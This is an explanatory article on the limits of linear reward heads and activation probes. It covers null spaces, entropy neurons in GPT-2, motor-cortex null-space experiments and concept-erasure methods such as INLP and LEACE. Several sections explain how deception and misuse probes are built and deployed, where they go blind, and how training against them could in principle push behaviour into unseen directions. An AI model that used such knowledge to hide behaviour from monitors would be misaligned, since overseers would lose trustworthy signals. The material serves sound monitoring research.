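# What a linear reward head or probe cannot see, and how training exploits it

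## Linear readouts and the directions they ignore

A linear readout is a formula that turns a neural network's internal state into one number. Developers of large language models use linear readouts mainly in reward models and linear probes. A reward model grades another model's answers during training, and its last step is a linear readout. A linear probe is a small classifier that checks a model's internal state for signs of something specific, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. In both cases, the readout is a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers, and many different sets of numbers have the same weighted sum. A model can therefore change a lot internally, and sometimes in its behaviour, while the score stays the same.

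A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network holds a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written h. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that Nadaf examined in *reward-lens* (2026), has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. You can picture h as an arrow in a space with d axes. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the entries of h. Linear readouts work as well as they do because many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions.

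The readout has one weight for each entry of h. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b to get the score, w·h + b.

### Reward heads

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which consists of a single vector w and a constant b. The reward is r = w·h + b, where h is the activation at the final token of the prompt and answer together. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. All eight have this linear form, which allowed the researchers to correct some of the models' mistakes by editing w alone.

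The weights are learned from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training treats the probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the network to make the raters' actual picks more probable. A 2-point lead in reward corresponds to an 88% chance of being picked. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so training depends only on w·(h_A − h_B). Training normally adjusts the layers beneath the head as well, and the network learns to represent whatever influenced the raters along w. In Skywork this happens late in the network. Nadaf projected each layer's activations onto w and found that the gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through the layers.

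Developers then use the finished reward model to train a policy, which is the language model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage, but it does not directly limit activations.

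One reason for the penalty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. A policy in training produces a huge number of answers. Some of them will score well for reasons the raters never had in mind, and the algorithm makes those answers more likely too.

### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network without retraining it, records the activations at one layer and looks for a w that separates the two groups. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each training pair contained the same true statement, once after a request to pretend to be an honest person and once after a request to pretend to be a dishonest one. They took the activations after layer 22 of 80 and fitted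 w by logistic regression, which chooses w and b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for activations labelled "deceptive" and near 0 for the others. It does this by minimising the sum of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) over all examples, where y is the label (1 or 0), plus a penalty on large weights.

A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and uses the result as w. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried both methods, and logistic regression was better at separating deceptive answers from unrelated text. The difference of means includes any difference between the groups' averages, while logistic regression can tilt w away from directions in which both groups vary widely. Two probes trained on the same data for the same concept can therefore ignore different directions.

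Each token in a reply gets a score, and these scores have to be combined into one. The deception probe averaged them. On long inputs, an average can hide a short dangerous passage, so in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried using the highest value of a running average that gives the newest token half the weight.

The last step is to apply a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) apply σ to the score and flag the text if the result exceeds a number τ. A lower τ catches more of the target texts but raises more false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies exceeded it, and their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies.

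Researchers who want a figure that does not depend on τ usually report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The deception probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at telling deceptive answers from honest ones. But AUROC can overstate how well a monitor works. When the researchers moved the probe two layers up, it still separated deceptive from honest answers decently, yet at the 1% threshold it caught almost nothing in two tests where the model plays a stock trader who hides an illegal tip. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for evaluating monitors, and measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

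Companies like probes mostly because they are cheap. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, whereas a text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one such monitor adds about 25% to the cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. The system requires roughly 1% extra computation, and over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two appear to pick up complementary signals, according to the system's technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

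Google DeepMind runs probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the other cases, about 8%, to a language model. They also found that probes fitted to short prompts did poorly on long ones. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two models in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer mid-stream while a separate check decides whether to block it.

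Some newer probes are not linear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, that carries a memory from token to token. With false alarms on harmless conversations limited to 5%, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. Without the memory and the learned layers before it, the probe would be linear, and even with them its last step is a weighted sum.

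### The seen part and the unseen part

Any activation splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to it:

seen part = (w·h / w·w) w

unseen part = h − seen part

The score depends on the seen part alone, because the product of w with anything at right angles to w is zero.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (5, 0). The score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Because w has length 1, the part of h along w is 3w = (1.8, 2.4). The remainder is (3.2, −2.4), which is orthogonal to w because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The part along w has length 3 and the remainder has length 4, so the larger part of this activation has no effect on the score.

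| Activation h | Score | Seen part | Unseen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 0) |
| (−1.4, 4.8) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (−3.2, 2.4) |
| (6, 0) | 3.6 | (2.16, 2.88) | (3.84, −2.88) |

The first three activations have the same score, so the score cannot distinguish them. The fourth is the same as the first except that its first entry is larger by 1, which raises the score by 0.6. The first axis is neither parallel nor perpendicular to w, so part of any change along that axis affects the score.

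The set of directions in which h can change without changing the score is the null space of the readout.

### What the dimension count proves

The null space of a single readout is a line when the activation has two entries, but it has 4,095 dimensions when the activation has 4,096. K readouts leave 4,096 − K dimensions if they are independent, meaning that no readout's weights are a linear combination of the others'. ArmoRM, the other reward model in Nadaf's study, scores 19 objectives from one activation, which leaves 4,077 dimensions free if the 19 readouts are independent. A linear probe that averages over tokens ignores even more. A 200-token reply has 819,200 numbers at a single layer of that size, and the probe reduces them to one.

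A linear readout can be useful even though it ignores most of h. A perfect deception probe and a vector of random weights both ignore 4,095 dimensions, so the number of ignored dimensions does not distinguish a good readout from a bad one. A probe should also ignore whatever is irrelevant to the property it measures. For example, a deception score should not change when the conversation moves from cooking to tax law.

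Most of the free directions may not matter. Activations from real text do not spread evenly through the space. If they hardly vary along a direction, or if later layers do not use it, freedom in that direction gives the model no new way to behave. The number 4,095 does not measure how much of the relevant behaviour lies in the null space, which is what we would need to know.

A readout misses a behaviour completely only if the behaviour's direction is exactly at right angles to w. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is nearly so. The cosine of its angle to w is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a step in that direction moves the score about 1/64 as far as an equal step along w. But the directions that a trained network uses are not random, and related properties often overlap. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave much higher scores to honest replies in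 scenarios about deception than to ordinary chat, and the researchers think it was responding partly to the topic. Because of such overlap, a readout can detect more than we would expect from the number of directions it ignores, but it is also less specific.

A network can also represent a concept in a form that no weighted sum picks out. This problem is separate from free directions, and adding more linear readouts does not help.

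### Which network the readout reads

A reward head is the last layer of the reward model, so the component of the final activation orthogonal to w has no effect on the reward. This activation belongs to the reward model, and the policy affects it only through the text it writes. Two policies that write the same answer to the same prompt therefore get the same reward, even if their internal computations differ. An unseen change here is a difference between two answers, such as an error in one of them, that does not change the activation along w.

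The split between what affects the reward and what doesn't is less clear in the reward model's lower layers. Nadaf measured how much each component of the network adds along w, then swapped that component's activations between the preferred and rejected answers to measure how much the reward depended on it. The correlation would be 1 if the two measures ranked the components identically, but it was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Later layers transform the output of earlier ones, so a signal orthogonal to w in a middle layer can still affect the reward.

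A probe can instead read the policy itself, often at an intermediate layer. The part of h that the probe ignores still passes through the remaining layers and helps determine what the model writes. Further training changes the model's weights, so the same text can produce a different h, which is called representation drift. A frozen probe, which has not been refitted since, may then give a new score to behaviour that has not changed, which is a case of decoupling. It may also give the same score as before to behaviour that has changed.

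A deployed model's weights are fixed, so drift becomes an issue only when the developer trains a new version. Drift matters more when probes are used during training, and labs have begun to examine activations from that stage. A system card Anthropic published in April 2026 has a section on monitoring internal activations across reinforcement learning transcripts. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, reasoning that activation patterns differ between models.

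## Null spaces that trained networks and brains already use

Researchers have found plenty of activity in the directions that a readout ignores, both in the output layer of language models and in monkeys' motor cortex, the brain area that drives the muscles. In language models, they have also worked out what some of this activity does.

### The output layer of GPT-2

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary with a matrix called the unembedding. The scores are called logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the activation has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the unembedding amounts to 50,257 linear readouts of the same activation. Because it has far more readouts than dimensions, the unembedding, unlike a reward head, can be sensitive to every direction in the activation. But Stolfo, Wu and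 colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that changes within a subspace of about a dozen dimensions barely affect the logits.

They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each direction has a singular value, listed in Σ from largest to smallest. Moving the activation one unit along a direction changes the logits by a vector whose length is that direction's singular value, and U gives the pattern of the change across tokens. A direction with a singular value of exactly zero belongs to the null space. Directions with tiny singular values barely change the logits, so together they form an effective null space.

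In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around index 755 of 768. Training left the last dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits, although the model could have used them to make finer distinctions between tokens.

### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in a layer computes one number from the activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it and adds the result back to the activation. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have large output vectors but hardly affect the logits directly. This was odd because weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in training language models, should have shrunk any neuron that contributed nothing. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens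 and low when the model is confident.

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output goes into the effective null space. For a neuron with output vector v, they computed

ρ = |V₀ᵀv| / |v|

where the columns of V₀ are the last k singular directions. The fraction ρ is 1 if the whole vector lies in the effective null space and 0 if none of it does. With k = 12, as in their analysis of GPT-2 Small, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

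Only two steps follow the last layer, normalisation and the unembedding, so the researchers suspected that the neurons worked through normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activation's entries from each entry, divides the result by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. A neuron that writes a large amount into the null space raises the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number and the logits shrink together. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits are 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the logits shrink to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

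To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured how much the loss changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This change is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the replacement while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the neuron's influence that passes through normalisation is

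1 − direct effect / total effect

They ran the test on 25,600 tokens of text. For 100 randomly selected neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

One of these neurons seems to act as a hedge against confident mistakes. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage repeats, because it can copy the earlier occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept this neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

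### What normalisation does to a linear readout

The same thing can happen to any linear readout placed after normalisation. Take a simplified case in which the score is w·h divided by the length of h:

s = w·h / |h|

Let w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 0). The score is 3/3 = 1. Adding 4 along the second axis, which is at right angles to w, changes the activation to (3, 4) and its length to 5, so the score falls to 3/5 = 0.6. The product w·h is 3 in both cases, so if we hold the divisor at 3, as in the direct-effect test, the score stays at 1. The total effect of the change is therefore a drop of 0.4, and the direct effect is zero.

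The score now depends only on the angle between h and w. Lengthening the component of h perpendicular to w moves the score towards zero but cannot change its sign. Scaling the whole activation has no effect, so (6, 8) scores 0.6, the same as (3, 4), although its component along w is twice as large.

RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama models, works like this example except for a constant factor and learned scales, which we can absorb into w. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of h's entries, so adding the same amount to every entry changes nothing computed from LayerNorm's output.

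A reward head normally replaces the unembedding, so it comes after the final normalisation. The split into seen and unseen parts holds exactly for the normalised activation that the head receives, but not for the last layer's output before normalisation. There, two answers can have the same component along w and still get different rewards because one activation is longer. A probe has this problem only if the researcher normalises the activations before scoring them, so anyone describing a probe's null space needs to say where in the network the probe is applied.

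Normalisation also makes a score harder to explain. Researchers often estimate a component's contribution by projecting its output onto the readout's weights while keeping the normalisation divisor fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this shortcut on GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The average error was about 49% of the average true effect. In a reward model, the shortcut would assign no effect to a component that lowers the reward only by making the activation longer.

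### Later work on language models

Baroni and colleagues also tested the entropy neurons by removing the step they rely on, LayerNorm's division. They replaced the divisor with a constant in one place at a time and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average values increased the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, this effect disappeared. A control model that kept LayerNorm but had the same extra training showed a weaker effect than the original, so the retraining explains part of the drop, but not why the effect vanished only in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident, although the researchers doubt that disabling the entropy neurons accounts for all of this.

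In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B. Instead of starting from individual neurons, they used a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Only 0.4% of the dictionary's entries had more than a fifth of their weight, by the researchers' measure, in the ten weakest singular directions of the unembedding. Removing one pair of these entries lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, but much less when the researchers froze the normalisation scale. Other entries in the same subspace had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers suspect these carry different signals.

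One candidate is the attention sink, a token that attention heads can attend to when attending to other tokens wouldn't be useful. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions, which he called dark. He found that some components of the network can write into these directions and others can read from them. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that the first token's activation lies almost entirely in this dark space, so the token can serve as an attention sink without distorting the logits. This use of ignored directions doesn't depend on normalising the final activation, because later layers can read the signal directly.

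Entropy neurons may also influence which answer a model gives. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the same sentence with its ending removed. A model can complete the sentence from what it learned in training (France), copy the false statement (Italy) or write something else. In the small model Phi-1.5, setting 12 entropy neurons to their average values switched the type of answer more often than doing the same to random neurons did in about 99% of control runs. Most of the switches were towards copying.

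The switches were rare, though. In the test runs, 0.4% of answers from training turned into copies, compared with 0.2% in the control runs. Of the answers that had been neither from training nor copied, 2.5% turned into copies, compared with 0.3% in the control runs. The results differed less from the controls in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B had relatively small output vectors, so the large output vectors that first drew attention to these neurons in GPT-2 are not a reliable sign of them in every model.

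Dividing all the logits by the same number cannot change which one is highest, so the changed answers must have another cause, probably the neurons' small direct effects or constants the network adds after normalisation. An effective null space only approximates a real one, so activity in it can still change the logits slightly, and a slight change can decide the answer when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

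### Preparing a movement without making it

When a monkey sees a target but has to wait for a signal before reaching, neurons in its motor cortex that help drive the arm become active during the wait, yet the arm stays still. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed that the changes in the neurons' firing cancel out. The standard explanation had been that this activity is a weaker version of the movement activity, too weak to set off the muscles. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity, one can fire faster while the other slows down by the same amount, and the muscle receives the same total. The paper calls activity patterns output-potent if they change the muscles' input and output-null if they don't.

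They fitted a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity during the reach, then applied it to the waiting period. The predicted muscle activity was close to zero, and most of the neural activity during the wait was in the map's null space. They found evidence of the same mechanism between the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and the primary motor cortex.

*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary on Kaufman's paper, pointed to a conflict with older experiments by Georgopoulos and colleagues. Those experiments used the same kind of linear map in a very similar task. The map's output pointed in the direction of the coming movement while the monkeys waited, so at least part of the waiting activity was output-potent. Lebedev suggested that eye position might explain the difference, because Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of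 the screen while they waited and Georgopoulos's did not. Gaze and attention both affect these neurons, so the apparent null space could reflect where the monkeys were looking and attending. Lebedev acknowledged that eye movements could instead have distorted the older results.

He also objected that the map's weights come from a regression, which finds correlations and does not establish which neurons drive which muscles. A map fitted to one part of a task may produce nothing meaningful in another part, even if no mechanism keeps the output at zero. This is a serious problem for the 2014 result, because a null space is only as reliable as the map that defines it. With a probe, we know w exactly, so we know which changes in the activations don't affect its output.

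The brain can also prepare to move without moving by means other than cancellation. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a brain area that helps the eyes follow moving objects. Preparatory activity there was not output-null, since it predicted eye movement while the eyes were still. They propose that it acts as a gain, multiplying the response to visual motion, so it doesn't move the eyes until something in view moves. When they briefly moved the target during the wait, the eyes responded at 3.02 degrees per second if the monkey expected fast targets and 2.27 if it expected slow ones. Entropy neurons also work by rescaling other signals, and a purely linear account would miss both effects.

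### A readout chosen by the experimenters

Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) knew the readout in *Constraints on neural redundancy* because they built it themselves. They recorded 85 to 94 neural units in the motor cortex of each of three monkeys and used a brain-computer interface to turn the activity into cursor movement. They reduced the recordings to the 10 dimensions that captured the largest shared variations in activity. Two of these controlled the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and the other eight had no effect on it.

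In each session, the monkeys first used one mapping from activity to cursor velocity and then learned another, with a different pair of controlling dimensions. The researchers compared six hypotheses for predicting activity in the eight unseen dimensions under the new mapping. They scored each by the mismatch between predicted and observed distributions, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for a complete mismatch.

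| Hypothesis | How the brain chooses among patterns that move the cursor identically | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | It uses the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Any physically possible unseen activity is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | It stays as close as possible to a baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | It draws unseen activity from everything recorded under the old mapping, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
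| Persistent strategy | It reuses the old pattern for that movement and corrects only the seen part | 17.4% |
| Fixed distribution | Unseen activity keeps the relation to seen activity that it had under the old mapping | 13.4% |

The fixed-distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions. Even a perfect hypothesis would have had an error of about 7% because the data were limited.

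They also looked at dimensions that had controlled the cursor under the old mapping but not the new one. Activity in these dimensions should have become more variable if the brain stopped controlling activity that had no effect on the cursor, and much less variable if the brain saved energy there. Its variability decreased only slightly. Activity that affected the cursor stayed linked to activity that didn't, even though the readout did not impose this link.

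Kao and Hennequin, in *Null Ain't Dull*, offer an explanation based on how neurons connect. Strong connections make some patterns of activity much easier to produce than others. If the inputs to the motor cortex have limited energy, they can produce only a certain range of patterns, regardless of which dimensions an experimenter connects to the cursor. A small simulated network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons behaved this way.

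In the monkeys, activity in eight of the ten dimensions had no effect on the cursor, yet it was largely predictable from activity in the other two. The same could be true of a language model whose probe is unaffected by thousands of dimensions, but we can't infer from an experiment on monkeys how strong the coupling would be there.

The result covers only one to two hours of practice with a new mapping, and Hennig and colleagues note that days or weeks of practice might loosen the constraints. They predicted the overall distribution of unseen activity, not its value at each moment, so that activity could still carry further information. A reviewer, in comments published with *Constraints on neural redundancy*, asked whether the coupling meant that the brain does not use null activity for computation or preparation. It doesn't mean that, because constrained activity can still be useful. *Preparatory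 activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of motor cortex research, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation.

### Use is not concealment

None of this is evidence that a network hides behaviour from a monitor. Training shaped GPT-2's entropy neurons through their effect on its predictions, and they were trained together with the unembedding, which maps their output to nearly zero. Developers usually fit a probe after training the network. If nothing in training depended on the probe's score, training created no comparable pressure to put anything in particular in the probe's null space.

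Anyone using a different readout could also detect the signals. Stolfo and colleagues located the effective null space from a single weight matrix, and Sun and colleagues found two dictionary entries in it whose activity closely tracks the entropy of Gemma's predictions.

The monkey experiment comes closest to showing what happens when a readout leaves most directions free. The monkeys received a reward only for moving the cursor to the target, so they could have done almost anything with the other eight dimensions. For an hour or two they mostly kept to their old patterns, but they had nothing to gain from changing them. Training could teach concealment only if it rewarded a behaviour while also penalising the score that detects it, and none of these experiments did that.

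## When no linear readout can find a concept

A readout with different weights can pick up the signals in GPT-2's effective null space, but some concepts are encoded in ways that no linear readout can detect. Most of what we know about these encodings comes from research on concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. Researchers developed these methods mainly to stop classifiers from using a person's gender or race, but the mathematics also gives the exact conditions under which a linear probe must fail.

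### Removing one direction at a time

The obvious way to erase a concept is to train a linear classifier for it and delete the direction that the classifier uses. This is rarely enough, because another classifier can usually find the concept in what remains. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the deletion. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

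1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's null space. This removes the seen part, so the classifier becomes useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

If the concept has two values, each round removes one dimension, and each new w is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Researchers have since applied null-space projection to reward models.

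To see why one round usually leaves something behind, let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Projecting onto the null space of w changes this difference to

Δ − (w·Δ / w·w) w

which is zero only if Δ and w are parallel. Suppose the averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the classifier reads only the first entry, so w = (1, 0). The projection sets the first entry to zero. The averages are now (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a new classifier can use the second entry.

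Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They used the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most strongly associated with women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy at first, 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, and 49.3% after 35. When the researchers instead removed ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", accuracy was still 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

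That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected along Δ itself and needed one projection where INLP needed 10 to 15. The classifiers in INLP were mostly support vector machines, which choose w from the examples near the boundary between the classes and ignore most of the others, so w can be far from parallel to Δ. The number of rounds therefore reflects how INLP picks its directions more than how many the concept needs. The extra rounds also had side effects. INLP had improved the embeddings' scores on a word-similarity test, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their own method.

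### The equal-means theorem

Projecting along Δ works because it gives both classes the same average activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from achieving a lower loss than a constant prediction.

A concept is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss that researchers use to fit probes are both convex.

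By the theorem, a concept is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The class means are equal exactly when every entry of h has zero covariance with the label, and also exactly when every linear readout has the same average score in every class.

The proof that equal means are sufficient takes only a few lines. Take any readout with score w·h + b, and let μ_z be the mean activation of class z. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to averages over any distribution, the readout's average loss within class z is at least the loss it would have if every example in the class received the class's average score. That average score is w·μ_z + b. If every class has the same mean μ, the average score is w·μ + b in all of them, so

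average loss of the readout ≥ average loss of always guessing w·μ + b

Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the readout, whatever w and b are.

For the converse, we can use the logistic loss and a label y that is 1 or 0. Let π be the share of examples with label 1. The best constant guess has w = 0 and gives every example the probability π. At that point, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (π − y)h, which equals

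−Cov(h, y) = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and moving w slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below that of the constant guess. The same formula shows why equal means and zero covariance are equivalent.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits make the class means equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it, for example, but would destroy everything else. Belrose and colleagues worked out which linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. They named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

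r(h) = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction W·Cov(h, y), or onto several directions if the concept has more than two values. If the activations do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and then whitens the activation, which stretches and rotates the space until the data vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that correlates with the label. W⁻¹ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts it from h.

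The projection is perpendicular in whitened space but generally not after the conversion back, so mathematicians call it oblique. An example from the appendix to *LEACE* shows why an oblique projection is better than a perpendicular one. The label and the first entry of each activation are independent, and each is 1 or −1. The second entry is their sum.

| Label | Original activation | After perpendicular projection | After LEACE |
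|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so guardedness requires any erasure to collapse the second axis, but it leaves open where the points end up. A perpendicular projection sets the second entry to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead uses the first entry to fill in the part of the second entry that did not come from the label, which reduces the average squared change to 1.

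*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is equivalent to deleting one direction when the activations have zero mean and are white. Real activations are often far from white, so the two methods can differ a lot. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 categories, from BERT, an early language model from Google. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing the most common category.

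### Equal means, different classes

The theorem concerns averages, and two classes with the same average can still differ in other ways. Suppose class A contains the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so the class is linearly guarded. But the product of the two entries is 1 for everything in A and −1 for everything in B, so a nonlinear probe that computes this product can separate the classes perfectly.

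A neural network can separate them too. One neuron can output x₁ + x₂ when this is positive and zero otherwise, and another can do the same with −(x₁ + x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for both points in A and 0 for both points in B. A linear probe applied after this extra layer can therefore find the concept, even though no linear readout of x₁ and x₂ could.

Something similar happens with real data. After INLP reduced linear accuracy on the gendered words to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same projected embeddings, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. With the single projection along Δ, accuracy was 81.6%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies LEACE to image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, and measures how well different classifiers can still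 detect the erased attribute.

| Classifier | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The linear classifiers did slightly better than chance on new data because LEACE makes the class means equal only in the sample used to fit it, and they still differ slightly in other samples. He and colleagues estimate that the squared size of this remaining difference, measured in whitened space, grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. An erasure fitted to a few thousand examples of 4,096 dimensions would therefore leave a substantial difference.

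### Guardedness limits loss, not ranking

Suppose four positive cases have scores of −3, 1, 1 and 1, and every negative case has a score of 0. The average is 0 in both classes, so the label is linearly guarded in these scores. But three of the four positive cases score higher than every negative case, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch three-quarters of the positive cases with no false alarms.

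The loss doesn't reflect this because the one bad miss adds so much to it. If we use the scores directly as logistic predictions and weight the two classes equally, the average loss is about 0.845, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time.

A newly trained probe would not normally find this ranking. He and colleagues point out that a probe that minimises logistic loss on linearly guarded data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. A readout chosen another way, such as a frozen probe from an earlier version of the model, could still rank the cases well. If a developer refits a probe on the data used for erasure and gets 0.5, the result only confirms that the erasure was computed correctly.

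A linear rule can also beat guessing on accuracy. In the example with classes A and B, the best linear predictor by loss is a constant, but the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" picks out only (1, 1) and so classifies three of the four points correctly. INLP's original definition of guardedness used accuracy, so these points would not be guarded by that definition.

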